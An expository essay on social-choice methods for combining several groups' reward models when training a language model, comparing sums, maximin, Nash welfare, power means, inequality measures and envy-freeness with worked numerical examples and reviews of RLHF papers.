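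*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) reviews machine-learned methods for collective decisions. It lists as an open problem who should choose the weights in a learned rule and how others could see and contest the choice. Adding unnormalised scores makes this harder, because an auditor reading the code would find every weight set to 1 and might reasonably conclude that there was nothing to contest.

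### Harsanyi's argument for adding

The best-known argument for adding group scores comes from the economist John Harsanyi, who proved his aggregation theorem in 1955. The theorem concerns preferences over lotteries and uses a kind of utility that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had defined from such preferences. We can assign a utility of 1 to A's favourite response, x, and 0 to its least favourite, y. If A's members are indifferent between getting z for certain and a lottery that gives x with probability 2/3 and y otherwise, then z has a utility of 2/3. Measuring utility this way puts all of A's preferences on an interval scale.

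A's reward model also places z two-thirds of the way from y to x, but it is based on how often A's members pick one response over another, and nobody has asked them about lotteries. Applying Harsanyi's theorem to reward scores requires assuming that these scores and utilities measured with lotteries differ only in their unit and zero. If we assume this for both groups, z has a utility of 2/3 for A and 0.8 for B.

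The theorem has three premises. First, each individual's preferences over lotteries satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, so a lottery is worth the average utility of its outcomes. Second, the overall ranking of lotteries, from best to worst for society, satisfies the same axioms. Third, the overall ranking respects a Pareto condition: a lottery that is at least as good for everyone is at least as good overall, and better overall if it is also better for someone. Harsanyi showed that the overall ranking must then follow a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities.

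Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, give an argument for this that needs very little mathematics. They use two people dividing fruit, but it works just as well with the two groups if we imagine for a moment that the developer can serve each group separately. Write $U(s, t)$ for the overall value of giving $s$ to A and $t$ to B. Set the zero where both groups get their least favourite response, so that $U(y, x) = 0$. Now compare two lotteries, each decided by a fair coin:

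- Either both groups get z, or both get their least favourite.
- Either A gets z while B gets its least favourite, or the other way round.

In both lotteries, each group has a half chance of z and a half chance of its least favourite. Each group is therefore indifferent between them, and by the Pareto condition they are equally good overall. Their expected values must be equal:

$$\tfrac12 U(z,z) + \tfrac12 \cdot 0 = \tfrac12 U(z,x) + \tfrac12 U(y,z).$$

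So $U(z,z) = U(z,x) + U(y,z)$, and the value of serving both groups is the sum of the values of serving each. In $U(z,x)$, B has its least favourite response and only A's outcome is open. The Pareto condition makes the overall ranking follow A's preferences in such cases, so $U(z,x)$ is A's utility for z multiplied by some weight $w_A$. The same reasoning for B gives

$$U(z,z) = \tfrac23 w_A + 0.8\, w_B.$$

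The weight $w_A$ is $U(x,x)$, the overall value of serving x to everybody, which gives A its favourite and B its least favourite. Likewise, $w_B$ is the overall value of serving y to everybody. To know the weights, the developer would already have to know how good it is to side with A compared with siding with B, which was the original question. The best response is x if $w_B$ is less than about 0.42 times $w_A$, y if it is more than 3.33 times $w_A$, and z in between. (These are the earlier thresholds of 1.25 and 10 divided by 3, because A's scores now run from 0 to 1 instead of 0 to 3.) All three responses are compatible with Harsanyi's assumptions.

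This version of the argument assumes that the groups' outcomes can be combined freely, which a shared policy doesn't allow. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that the theorem can also be proved without that assumption, though the algebra is then harder and the weights may not be unique.

People sometimes state the theorem without weights because the unit of each person's utility is arbitrary. We can choose units with the weights already built in, and the formula becomes a plain sum. The theorem establishes that an unweighted sum is correct in some set of units, but it doesn't identify which.

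Equal weights require a further premise. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk use a principle of impartiality, on which two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being. This puts everyone's utilities on one scale, but applying it requires knowing when two people are at the same level, and group reward models don't provide such level comparisons either. Harsanyi held that people who accept his premises must act as if they could compare utilities between persons, much as a rational gambler must act as if every hypothesis had a probability. This seems to describe a developer who adds scores, but it doesn't help the developer decide which comparison to act on.

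### Do the utilities measure what matters?

Harsanyi took his theorem to support utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the largest sum of well-being. Amartya Sen objected that the theorem gives "only linearity". Von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities describe how people rank lotteries, and Harsanyi had not shown that they also measure how well off people are. John Weymark added in 1991 that even the linearity depends on a convention. Many functions represent the same ranking of lotteries, and expected utility is a convenient choice among them. With others, the overall value would no longer be a plain sum.

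Gustafsson and Kowalczyk give an example in which utility is the square root of well-being. In one outcome, two people each have 5 units of well-being. In another, one person has 10 and the other has none. Total well-being is the same in both, but total utility is 4.5 in the equal outcome and 3.2 in the unequal one, so the equal outcome ranks higher under Harsanyi's theorem. The result is prioritarianism, a rival of utilitarianism which holds that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off.

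For reward models, the objection would mean that a common unit isn't enough. Suppose B's well-being were the square of its score, so that z gives B 0.64 instead of 0.8. The choice would then switch from x to z at a weight on B of 1.56 instead of 1.25, and from z to y at about 5.6 instead of 10. No multiplier on B's scores can correct for this, because squaring changes the shape of the scale.

Harsanyi replied that Sen was only refusing to call utility by its name. Greaves gives a better reply in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, arguing that "well-being" probably had no precise numerical meaning, at least before decision theory. Sen's objection assumes that it had one, which utility might fail to match. Similarly, someone who calls one box twice the size of another might mean twice the height or twice the volume, and there may be no fact about which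 they meant. On this view, Harsanyi was free to make the word precise using lotteries, and the dispute is mostly about language.

Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, answer Sen more directly. They start with an observer who already ranks certain outcomes by the sum of well-being, as the classical utilitarians did, and who then extends this ranking to lotteries in a way that satisfies Harsanyi's premises. If $v_i$ is person $i$'s well-being and $f_i(v_i)$ is their von Neumann–Morgenstern utility, Harsanyi's theorem requires

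$$f\Big(\sum_i v_i\Big) = \sum_i f_i(v_i)$$

for some function $f$, once the weights are built into the $f_i$. Given some technical conditions, including enough variety in people's preferences, this equation holds only if every $f_i$ is a straight line with the same slope. Utility and well-being then agree up to a unit and a zero, and the square-root case cannot arise. The argument depends on the observer being able to extend the ranking in that way, which a prioritarian has no reason to grant.

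Ten years earlier, Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, had considered a different defence of Harsanyi, by John Broome and Mathias Risse. He conceded that they had identified a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but still found their defence normatively inadequate. The dispute may matter less for combining reward models than its length suggests, because even if Harsanyi's defenders are right, the developer still has to find B's weight. Greaves accepts that Harsanyi established at most a weighted sum, and Fleurbaey and Mongin acknowledge that their own result doesn't show that the weights are equal.

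### What follows if a common unit exists

Suppose the groups did share a common unit, so that a point meant the same for A as for B, but the zeros remained arbitrary. Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers showed in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice* (1976) that the developer should then add the groups' scores. Maskin's *A Theorem on Utilitarianism* summarises the result: any rule that satisfies several reasonable properties, and may use unit comparisons but not level comparisons, must be the utilitarian sum. Roughly, the properties are that the rule ranks two options using only their scores, respects the Pareto condition, and does not depend on which group has which scores.

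With two groups, we can write each option as a pair of scores, A's first. Response x is (3, 0) and z is (2, 0.8). We compare x with an imaginary response at (2, 1). Since A's zero is arbitrary, we can subtract 2 from A's scores without affecting the ranking, which turns x into (1, 0) and the imaginary response into (0, 1). These differ only in which group has the point, so x and the imaginary response are equally good. The imaginary response is better than z, because B scores higher and A scores the same. So x is better than z, as their totals of 3 and 2.8 imply. The same steps show that any two options with equal totals are equally good.

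The weights come in at the step that treats (1, 0) and (0, 1) as equally good. This step follows from treating the groups alike, which seems a minimal demand of fairness, but it makes one point matter as much for A as for B. That is only reasonable if the points share a unit. Suppose we double B's scores, so that the two outcomes become (1, 0) and (0, 2). A rule that passed the invariance test would still have to treat them as equally good. Then (0, 2) would be no better than (0, 1), since both would be as good as (1, 0), even though B is better off and A is no worse off. So no rule with the other properties can pass the invariance test.

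Maskin considers it somewhat arbitrary to allow comparisons of units but not of levels, and derives a similar result allowing both. A more basic complaint is that d'Aspremont and Gevers assume the unit comparisons without explaining where they come from. Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, try to address this by working out when a set of utilities has a common unit. They too find that a planner who relies on such a unit, and otherwise satisfies Arrow's axioms, has to add utilities. However, they find that there may be several common units, and that the resulting sums will generally rank the options differently.

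Even with a common unit, adding scores can't take account of which group is worse off. Shifting all of B's scores by the same amount doesn't change which response has the highest sum, just as shifting A's by 2 made no difference above. With the raw scores, x has the highest sum although B likes it least, and this would still be true if B's members were already much worse served than A's.

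## Protecting the worst-off group and multiplying scores

Two other rules are often proposed as fairer than a sum. One uses only the score of the lowest-scoring group, and the other multiplies the groups' scores, so that a score near zero greatly lowers the product. The arbitrary choice of zero point for each group's scores doesn't affect which option has the highest sum, but it can change which option either of these rules selects.

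### Maximin

Maximin chooses the response whose lowest group score is highest. With each group's worst response set to zero, the lowest scores are 0 for x, 0 for y and 0.8 for z, so maximin chooses z, the compromise.

Adding 10 to all of B's scores changes none of B's predicted choices. But A's scores are then the lowest for every response, at 3 for x, 2 for z and 0 for y, so maximin picks x. Adding anything above 2 to B's scores is enough to get x, and adding more than 0.8 to A's scores instead leads to y. With a large enough constant, the rule gives the group whose scores were not raised its favourite response, and the developer can still describe this as protecting the worst-off.

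Setting each group's best response to zero instead makes x and z tie at −1. A slight increase in B's unit then favours z, and a slight decrease favours x. Maximin therefore needs level comparisons that hold across the whole range of scores, which requires a common unit as well as a common zero.

The unit matters more when the developer can choose a lottery. Suppose there is no KL penalty and each group's worst response scores zero. The maximin policy then serves z 45% of the time and y 55%, which gives both groups an average score of 0.91. If we double B's scores, it serves z 83% of the time and y 17%. If we triple them, it serves z 88% of the time and x 12%. Larger scores for B therefore move the policy away from B's favourite, the opposite of their effect under a sum. A group whose scores are small only because its members choose erratically can therefore look badly off and get extra protection.

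### When level comparisons lead to leximin

Maximin depends only on the lowest-scoring group's score. If A's score for z rose from 2 to 5, z's maximin value would not improve. Leximin fixes this by comparing the lowest scores first and, if they are equal, the next lowest, and so on.

The article by d'Aspremont and Gevers that derives the sum from unit comparisons also derives leximin from level comparisons. The leximin derivation assumes that we can tell which groups are worse off than others, but that the sizes of gains mean nothing. Applying the same increasing transformation to every group's scores must therefore leave the ranking of options unchanged. The other conditions are the same as for the sum.

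When there are only two groups, we can write each option as its lower score followed by its higher score, because the rule treats the groups alike. Response z becomes (0.8, 2) and x becomes (0, 3). If one option were at least as high in both places, the Pareto condition would decide the ranking, but z has the higher minimum and x has the higher maximum. A shared transformation can raise the 3 to 1,000 or lower it to 2.01, and can turn this case into any other case with four different numbers in the same order. The rule must therefore decide all such cases the same way, either always for the higher minimum or always for the higher maximum. (They can't all be ties, because (0, 3) and (0, 4) would then both tie with (0.8, 2), even though (0, 4) is better than (0, 3).) If we require the higher minimum to win at least once, only leximin is left. With more than two groups, the theorem also requires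 that groups with the same score under both options not affect the ranking.

This is a good argument for leximin when we know who is worse off but can't measure anybody's gains. Group reward models, however, measure gains within each group but don't establish which group is worse off.

### Maximin in language model training

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) applied maximin to language models. Its method can find the groups itself. It starts with several reward models, assigns each person to the one that best predicts their choices, retrains each model on the people assigned to it, and repeats the assignment and retraining. Then, in each round of training the language model, the algorithm computes the average reward each group's model gives the current policy, finds the group with the lowest average, and updates the policy to raise that group's reward, subject to a KL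 penalty.

The "worst-off" group here is the one whose reward model currently gives the lowest average score. Comparisons leave the zero point of the scores arbitrary for each prompt separately, so each group's average includes an arbitrary constant. If these constants differ enough, the algorithm could pick the same group in every round, however well the policy already served it.

Chakraborty and colleagues first tested the method on GPT-2, a small and now very old language model. A majority that liked positive film reviews supplied 80% of the simulated preference data, and a minority that liked short ones supplied the other 20%. Ordinary RLHF produced reviews that were positive but long, while their method produced reviews that were both positive and short. This is encouraging, but the two groups' wishes were easy to reconcile.

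A larger test used a model with 7 billion parameters, and GPT-4 both simulated the annotators and judged the results. For the first of three pairs of groups, the maximin policy's responses beat the original model's 57.5% of the time by one group's standards and 60.0% by the other's. A policy trained with a single reward model, on data with ten majority users for each minority user, won 55.1% and 45.1% of the time. However, the maximin policy appears to have used evenly split data, and with such data the single-reward policy won 56.0% and 52.0% of the time. For the other two pairs, the single-reward policy with evenly split data was only about one to three points behind maximin. The test used 50 prompts, so differences that small could be due to chance.

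These win rates don't depend on anyone's units, because each one compares two responses by a single group's standards. They are reasonable evidence that the method served minorities better than pooling did, but they don't establish that the algorithm correctly identified the worst-off group. *MPO* (2025), which proposes a less resource-intensive way to combine preferences, adds that balancing competing objectives makes training unstable and that training several reward models takes a lot of resources.

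A reward model for a small group may also be inaccurate because it is trained on little data. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, repeated the film-review experiment with minorities of different sizes. With MaxMin-RLHF, the two groups reached rough parity only when the minority supplied about 20% of the data. In their alternative, the groups' reward models share a layer of features learned from all groups' comparisons, and each group has its own weights on those features. The policy still maximises the reward of the lowest-scoring group, with a deduction for uncertainty about the rewards.

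They tested this on film reviews and on school mathematics problems, where the majority mostly wanted brief answers and the minority mostly wanted step-by-step, Socratic explanations. The table gives the minority's average score:

| Minority share of data | Reviews, MaxMin | Reviews, SharedRep | Maths, MaxMin | Maths, SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
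| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | not reported | not reported | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

A maximin policy trained on the true scores reached 0.808 on reviews and 0.415 on mathematics. Sharing features helped most when the minority was small. On mathematics, sharing features did slightly worse once the minority supplied at least 15% of the data, perhaps because the shared features limited what the minority's model could represent.

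In these experiments, each group's true score was a weighted average of normalised measures such as brevity and positive sentiment. This put the groups on a common scale, so "worst-off" had a definite meaning. But the reward models learned only from comparisons, and sharing features across groups doesn't recover that scale, because a group that chooses more consistently still gets larger gaps between its scores.

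### Multiplying gains over a zero point

The product rule goes back to John Nash's work on bargaining in the early 1950s. Each group $g$ has a zero point $d_g$, which in bargaining is what it would get if the parties failed to agree. Nash welfare is the product of everyone's gains over their zero points:

$$N(s) = \prod_g \big(r_g(s) - d_g\big),$$

where only options that leave every gain positive (or at least not negative) are considered.

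Suppose we multiply each group's scores, and its zero point, by a positive number $a_g$. Each gain is then $a_g$ times as large, so

$$N'(s) = \prod_g a_g\big(r_g(s) - d_g\big) = \Big(\prod_g a_g\Big) N(s).$$

The factor in front is the same for every option, so the Nash welfare ranking doesn't depend on any group's unit. If we instead add $b_g$ to a group's scores and leave its zero point $d_g$ alone, its gain becomes $r_g(s) + b_g - d_g$. The extra $b_g$ doesn't factor out, so the ranking can change.

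In the example, with each group's worst response as its zero point, the products are 0 for x, 1.6 for z and 0 for y, so z wins. If we add 10 to B's scores but leave B's zero point at 0, the products become 30 for x, 21.6 for z and 0 for y, so x wins. x wins whenever we add more than 1.6.

The choice of zero point implicitly weights the groups. Maximising the product of the gains is the same as maximising the sum of their logarithms, and adding a small $\delta$ to a gain of $G$ raises its logarithm by about $\delta/G$. At z, a small gain for B therefore counts 1/0.8 = 1.25 per point, against 1/2 for A. After the shift, a small gain for B counts only 1/10.8, or about 0.09, per point. Multiplying B's scores and zero point by five would cut the weight per point to a fifth, which exactly cancels the change of unit.

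Shifting a group's scores does no harm if the zero point shifts with them. This happens when the zero point is the group's score for some outcome, such as its worst response or an existing policy, because $d_g$ then becomes $a_g d_g + b_g$ and $b_g$ cancels in the subtraction. With such a baseline, Nash welfare passes the invariance test. If there is a KL penalty, the developer should maximise the logarithm of the product, because rescaling multiplies the product by a constant, which changes its size relative to the penalty, but only adds a constant to the logarithm. The developer still has to choose which outcome to use as the baseline.

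### How multi-party RLHF sets the zero

*Provable Multi-Party Reinforcement Learning with Diverse Human Feedback* (Zhong, Deng and colleagues, 2024) studied how to learn a shared policy from several parties' comparisons, with Nash welfare as the main objective. For each prompt, an early version set each party's zero at that party's lowest score for any response. This passes the invariance test, but the result depends on which responses are on the list.

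Suppose we add a fourth response, w, which B hates. It scores 10 points below x for B and 1 for A. B's worst response is now w, so B's gains are 10 for x, 10.8 for z and 11 for y. The products for x, z, y and w are 30, 21.6, 0 and 0. The developer now serves x, the response B liked least of the original three. Adding w, which nobody would serve, makes B look well off by raising its gain from each of the other responses by 10, the same as the earlier shift. A language model can produce any text, so its worst response for a group is probably grotesque, and a reward model's score for it would be mostly guesswork.

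The current version of the paper instead adds the same constant, $C_0$, to every party's rewards so that they are all positive. Zhong and colleagues note that the constant cancels out of every comparison, and that different constants may lead to different policies. Their guarantees hold only for the constant chosen.

If we add a constant $C$ to both groups' scores in our example, the product is $C(3 + C)$ for x and $(2 + C)(0.8 + C)$ for z. Response x overtakes z when $C$ exceeds 8. A larger constant makes the groups' weights per point more nearly equal, so the product behaves more like a sum.

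Adding $C$ also makes the result depend on units again, as it does with the sum. With $C$ at 10, the products for x and z are 130 and 129.6, so x wins. If we double B's raw scores before adding the same 10, the products are 130 and 139.2, so z wins. Nash welfare rankings are independent of units only if the zero point is rescaled along with the scores, and a fixed constant isn't rescaled.

Zhong and colleagues estimate the parties' rewards jointly and judge each policy by the least favourable rewards that are plausible given the data. They prove that performance improves with more data at the same rate for the average, the minimum and the product. In a simulation with 24 parties, their method came closer to the highest achievable Nash welfare than a single pooled reward model did, and it also did better on the average and the minimum. These results are good reasons to keep the parties' data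 separate, but they don't help with choosing the zero, because the simulation used true rewards whose zero the researchers had already fixed.

### Is a reference policy a fair baseline?

The early version of the paper mentions another option, each party's average reward under a reference policy. One advantage is that this policy is an actual outcome, the same for every group, so its score moves with any rescaling. Developers can also sample from it, which is more reliable than searching for the worst possible response. A group's gain then measures how much better off it is than it would have been without the new training.

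When Nash welfare measures gains from the reference policy's average scores, it carries over any bias in that policy. If the reference policy serves x, z and y equally often, A's average is 1.67 and B's is 0.6. Only z beats both averages, and Nash welfare selects it every time, even if lotteries are allowed. If the reference policy instead serves x 80% of the time and the other two 10% each, A's average is 2.6 and B's is 0.18. No single response beats both averages, and the lottery that Nash welfare selects serves x 69% of the time and z 31%. The groups' preferences are the same in both cases, but in the second A keeps most of the advantage the reference policy gave it.

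In bargaining, a zero point has some moral force because each party can get it by walking away. Group A can't walk away with the reference policy, which belongs to the developer. The policy may also favour A only because people like A's members have put more text online. A reference policy therefore seems defensible for limited purposes, such as checking that an update's improvements are shared reasonably between groups. It is a poor baseline for deciding what the groups are owed if there is reason to think it was unfair to begin with.

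### Between the average and the minimum

Some rules give extra weight to low scores without ignoring the others. Zhong and colleagues use a family of power means, which for $M$ parties with positive average rewards $v_1, \dots, v_M$ is

$$W_\alpha = \left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} v_m^{\alpha}\right)^{1/\alpha}, \qquad \alpha \le 1,\ \alpha \ne 0.$$

The power mean of the groups' scores, with exponent α, is their average when α = 1. As α goes to zero, it approaches the geometric mean, which ranks options as Nash welfare does. As α goes to minus infinity, it approaches the minimum score.

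The family used by Park and colleagues, which takes exponentials of the scores, also moves from the average toward the minimum as α falls from zero. In the example, the choice changes from x to z once α falls below about −0.1. This threshold depends on the unit of the scores. Doubling all the scores has the same effect on the ranking as doubling α, so the threshold would then be about −0.05. A developer therefore can't call a particular α "moderately egalitarian" without saying how large a point is.

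The two families come from nearly the same axioms. Both sets include the Pigou-Dalton principle, which favours moving a point from a better-off party to a worse-off one as long as the gap between them narrows. Park and colleagues also require that adding the same constant to everyone's scores leave the ranking unchanged, whereas Zhong and colleagues require this for multiplying everyone's scores by the same number. Neither axiom covers shifting or rescaling one group's scores alone, yet training reward models separately leaves each group's shift and scale arbitrary. The Pigou-Dalton principle also assumes that we know who is better off and that a point is worth the same to both parties.

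In the table, "Yes" means that the change can never alter the rule's ranking of options, leaving aside the KL penalty.

| Rule | Same constant added to all | Different constants | Same multiplier for all | Different multipliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Maximin, leximin | yes | no | yes | no |
| Maximin on gains over a baseline policy | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Product of raw scores | no | no | yes | yes |
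| Product of gains over a baseline policy | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Power means, other than the average, product and minimum | no | no | yes | no |
| Park family, between the average and the minimum | yes | no | no | no |

Rules close to the minimum also reward exaggeration. In an example from Park and colleagues, people state how strongly they favour each of two answers, as probabilities. One person's true opinion is 0.6 for the first answer and 0.4 for the second, and everyone else's is 0.2 and 0.8. The rule takes the lowest probability for each answer and rescales the two to sum to one, which gives 1/3 and 2/3. If the first person instead reports 13/15 and 2/15, the result is 0.6 and 0.4, which is what that person wanted, no matter how many others there are. Park and colleagues propose charging people for the effect their reports have on others, which would be hard to arrange for ordinary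 annotators.

### Measuring inequality in rewards

A developer might also measure how unequal the groups' scores are and penalise policies for it. One standard measure of income inequality is the Gini coefficient. For two groups, it is the difference between their scores divided by twice their total. Under z, the scores are 2 and 0.8, so the coefficient is 0.21. Under both x and y, it is 0.5, the highest value possible with two groups.

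Multiplying B's scores by 2.5, or adding 1.2 to them, makes the two groups' scores for z equal and reduces the Gini coefficient to zero. Adding 10 to both groups' scores makes z look almost perfectly equal, with a coefficient of 0.03. The Gini coefficient stays the same only when all groups' scores are multiplied by the same number. The plain gap between scores stays the same when a shared constant is added, and a shared multiplier changes its size but not which option has the smaller gap. Separate changes to each group's scores can alter the results of both measures, so a report that a policy has "reduced inequality between groups" means little without an explanation of how the scores were made comparable.

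Zhong and colleagues measured inequality in regret, which is how far a party falls short of the best score it could have had. Adding a constant to a party's scores doesn't change its regret, because the best score and the actual score move equally. But regret still depends on the unit of the scores. Under z, A's regret is 1 and B's is 0.2, but multiplying B's scores by five makes both regrets 1 and removes the inequality.

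## The envy test: each group judges by its own scores

The envy test applies when groups can receive different responses, and it checks whether any group would rather have what another group receives. Unlike all the rules so far, it never compares numbers from A's reward model with numbers from B's.

Suppose A receives $s_A$ and B receives $s_B$. Group A does not envy B if

$$r_A(s_A) \ge r_A(s_B),$$

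and B does not envy A if $r_B(s_B) \ge r_B(s_A)$. An allocation, meaning a list of who receives what, is envy-free if these inequalities hold for every pair of groups.

The economist Jan Tinbergen described the envy test in 1953, after conversations with the physicist Paul Ehrenfest. Thomson (2007), in *Fair Allocation Rules*, notes that it became known only through Duncan Foley, who proposed it in 1967. Varian (1974), in *Equity, envy, and efficiency*, called an allocation fair if it was both envy-free and Pareto-efficient. According to an *Editors' Note* to a later essay by Varian, the philosopher Ronald Dworkin relied heavily on the test in his 1981 account of equality of resources.

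According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice*, an allocation is envy-free exactly when everyone could have chosen their own share from the same menu. So if the developer offered both responses to both groups, neither group would want to switch. This seems the best reason to treat the test as a test of fairness. "Envy" is a technical term here, and as the encyclopedia notes, someone can envy a person in this sense without knowing that the person exists.

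### Why rescaling cannot create or remove envy

Rescaling A's scores turns the condition for A not to envy B into

$$a_A r_A(s_A) + b_A \ge a_A r_A(s_B) + b_A.$$

Subtracting $b_A$ from both sides and dividing by $a_A$, which is positive, gives the original inequality. B's scores don't appear in it, so changing them can't affect whether A envies B. The same holds for every pair of groups, so the envy test passes the invariance test. Pareto efficiency also passes, because it compares each group's scores only with that group's other scores.

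A group's choice consistency doesn't affect the result of the envy test either, because under the Bradley-Terry model it changes the size of a score gap but not which response scores higher. Caradonna and Raines describe a broad consensus among economists that comparing utilities between people requires outside normative judgements. The envy test doesn't require them because it never compares one group's scores with another's.

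When each group receives a single response, only the order of its scores matters, so any change that preserves the order is harmless. For lotteries over responses, the order is not enough. *Envy-Free Classification* (Balcan and Noothigattu, 2018) extends the test to lotteries by comparing average utilities, which suits language models because a policy gives a lottery for each prompt. Rescaling A's scores turns an average of $v$ into $a_A v + b_A$, so the proof still works. The arbitrary zero for each prompt also cancels if we score both policies on the same prompts.

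Other order-preserving changes can alter the result for lotteries. Suppose A receives x with probability 0.7 and y otherwise, and B receives z. A scores x at 3, z at 2 and y at 0, so its lottery averages 2.1 and A does not envy B. If we take the square root of each of A's scores, the order stays the same, but the lottery now averages 1.21 and z scores 1.41, so A envies B. Applying the test to lotteries therefore assumes that a group's scores reflect how it would rank lotteries. Applying Harsanyi's theorem to reward scores requires the same assumption, but it also requires setting weights, which the envy test does not.

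A developer could also ignore the scores and ask A's members to choose between the two responses, which can give a different answer. In the earlier example of a group with inconsistent fitted scores, 55% of members prefer x to z, but the reward model scores z higher. If that group receives z while another receives x, the scores show no envy. Direct choices seem to be better evidence here, since they show that most members would rather have the other group's response.

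### The test applied to the two groups

The table covers every way of giving A and B different responses, and one way of giving them the same response:

| A receives | B receives | A's score for its own, and for B's | B's score for its own, and for A's | Who envies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | y | 3, 0 | 1, 0 | nobody |
| x | z | 3, 2 | 0.8, 0 | nobody |
| z | y | 2, 0 | 1, 0.8 | nobody |
| z | z | 2, 2 | 0.8, 0.8 | nobody |
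| y | x | 0, 3 | 0, 1 | both |
| z | x | 2, 3 | 0, 0.8 | both |
| y | z | 0, 2 | 0.8, 1 | both |

Multiplying B's scores by five changes the fourth column but not the last. The groups in this table rank the responses in opposite orders, so whenever one group would rather have the other's response, the envy is mutual.

An envy-free allocation can still be a poor one. Serving x to A and z to B is envy-free, but switching B to y, if it is available, would help B without making A worse off. Serving z to both groups is also envy-free, although both would prefer the allocation in the first row. Any response served to both groups passes the test, because neither group can prefer the other's outcome when the outcomes are the same, so the test can't help a developer who has to choose one response for everybody.

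If the developer can serve the groups separately, giving each group its favourite outcome is envy-free. Balcan and Noothigattu make this point about "non-excludable" outcomes, which can be given to one person without being taken from another. The same allocation is also optimal under a sum, maximin or a product of gains, whatever the units, so we hardly need an envy test to find it. The test becomes useful when a constraint, such as limited computing power or the developer's own aims, prevents the developer from giving every group its favourite. Economists developed it for such cases of scarcity.

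### Markets with equal budgets

Suppose two people have to divide 12 apples and 12 pears. The first person values an apple twice as much as a pear, and the second values a pear twice as much as an apple, so we can score each person's preferred fruit at 2 and the other at 1. An equal split gives each person six of each fruit, for a score of 18. This is envy-free because the shares are identical, but it is inefficient because both would score 24 if they traded so that the first had all the apples and the second all the pears.

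A market with equal budgets leads to the better division. Each person gets 12 tokens, and every piece of fruit costs one token. The first person buys 12 apples and the second buys 12 pears, so supply matches demand. Neither envies the other, because each could have bought the other's fruit and chose not to.

The result is also efficient. Suppose another division were better for one person and no worse for the other. The person who gains must be getting fruit that costs more than 12 tokens, or they would have bought it already. The other person's fruit must cost at least 12 tokens, because if something cheaper were just as good, they could have bought it and spent the change on more fruit. The two shares would then cost more than 24 tokens, but all the fruit together costs exactly 24.

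Thomson gives the general result for dividing goods that already exist. Envy-free and efficient allocations exist if people always prefer more to less and have convex preferences, meaning roughly that they like mixtures at least as much as extremes. If preferences are not convex, there may be no such allocation. François Maniquet found cases with three people and two goods in which every efficient allocation gives one person more of one good than somebody else gets, and at least as much of the other good.

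There can also be many envy-free and efficient allocations. If the first person gets all the apples and three pears, the second gets nine pears and scores 18. The second person also scores the first person's share at 18, so there is still no envy. This division is efficient too, but the first person now scores 27 while the second gains nothing over an equal split. Varian showed in 1976 that in a large population with sufficiently varied preferences, only the equal-budget market outcome is both envy-free and efficient, but a developer with two groups can't rely on that result.

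### Production and goods that cannot be divided

Elisha Pazner and David Schmeidler found in 1974 that an allocation that is both envy-free and efficient may not exist when people have to produce the goods. For example, one person can bake 10 loaves in a day but dislikes the work as much as losing 9 loaves. The other can't bake, but would mind a day's work only as much as losing 2 loaves. Efficiency requires the other person to rest and the baker to work all day, since the bread is worth more than the effort.

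Suppose the baker keeps $c$ loaves. The baker does not envy the person resting if $c - 9 \ge 10 - c$, so $c$ must be at least 9.5. The person resting does not envy the baker if $10 - c \ge c - 2$, so $c$ can be at most 6. No division of the bread meets both conditions.

Envy-free and efficient allocations can fail to exist when people can either put their labour into production or keep it as leisure. Kranich (2017), in *Equity in Production Economies with Dedicated Factors*, shows that under standard assumptions such allocations do exist when nobody can consume the inputs to production directly. He still argues that the envy test is not a suitable standard of fairness in such economies.

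Indivisible goods cause a similar problem, which could arise with language models. The example could also include a response q that needs so much computing that the developer can provide it to only one group. Group A scores q at 4 and B scores it at 2, so both like it best. No efficient allocation is then envy-free. Whichever group receives q, the other envies it. Serving x to A and y to B avoids envy but is inefficient, because A could receive q instead without making B worse off.

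A lottery can help. If a fair coin decides which group receives q, and the other group receives its favourite among the cheaper responses, then by A's scores A's prospects are worth 3.5 and B's are worth 2. By B's scores, B's prospects are worth 1.5 and A's are worth 1. Neither group envies the other before the toss, and this holds for any chance of A winning between 20% and 67%. But after the toss, one group will envy the other.

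Alkan, Demange and Gale (1991), in *Fair Allocation of Indivisible Goods and Criteria of Justice*, prove that efficient and envy-free allocations exist when there is enough money to distribute with the objects. If one person values an object at £60 and another values it at £40, the first should get the object and the second should get between £40 and £60 more cash than the first. With £100 to share out, giving £25 to the first and £75 to the second would work. With only £30, the second person would be envious even if they got all of it.

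### Can an allocation without envy be unfair?

The envy test ignores need. Suppose B's members read only Hindi, and the language model writes excellent English but clumsy Hindi. A gets the English response and B gets the Hindi one. B scores the English response even lower than the clumsy Hindi one, so B doesn't envy A. Yet the language model serves B's members badly, and a fairness test ought to detect this kind of disadvantage.

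One remedy is to compare people's whole situations, including things nobody can transfer. Fleurbaey (2008), in *To Envy or To Be Envied?*, examines this approach for handicaps, skills and other circumstances for which people aren't responsible. If person $i$ has money $m_i$ and circumstances $c_i$, then $i$ does not envy $j$ if

$$u_i(m_i, c_i) \ge u_i(m_j, c_j),$$

where $u_i$ represents $i$'s own preferences over both. A person with a disability could then envy someone who has the same income and no disability. In the Hindi example, B's members would consider having the English response along with the ability to read it. This version still passes the invariance test, but choices between responses don't tell the developer how people would make such a comparison.

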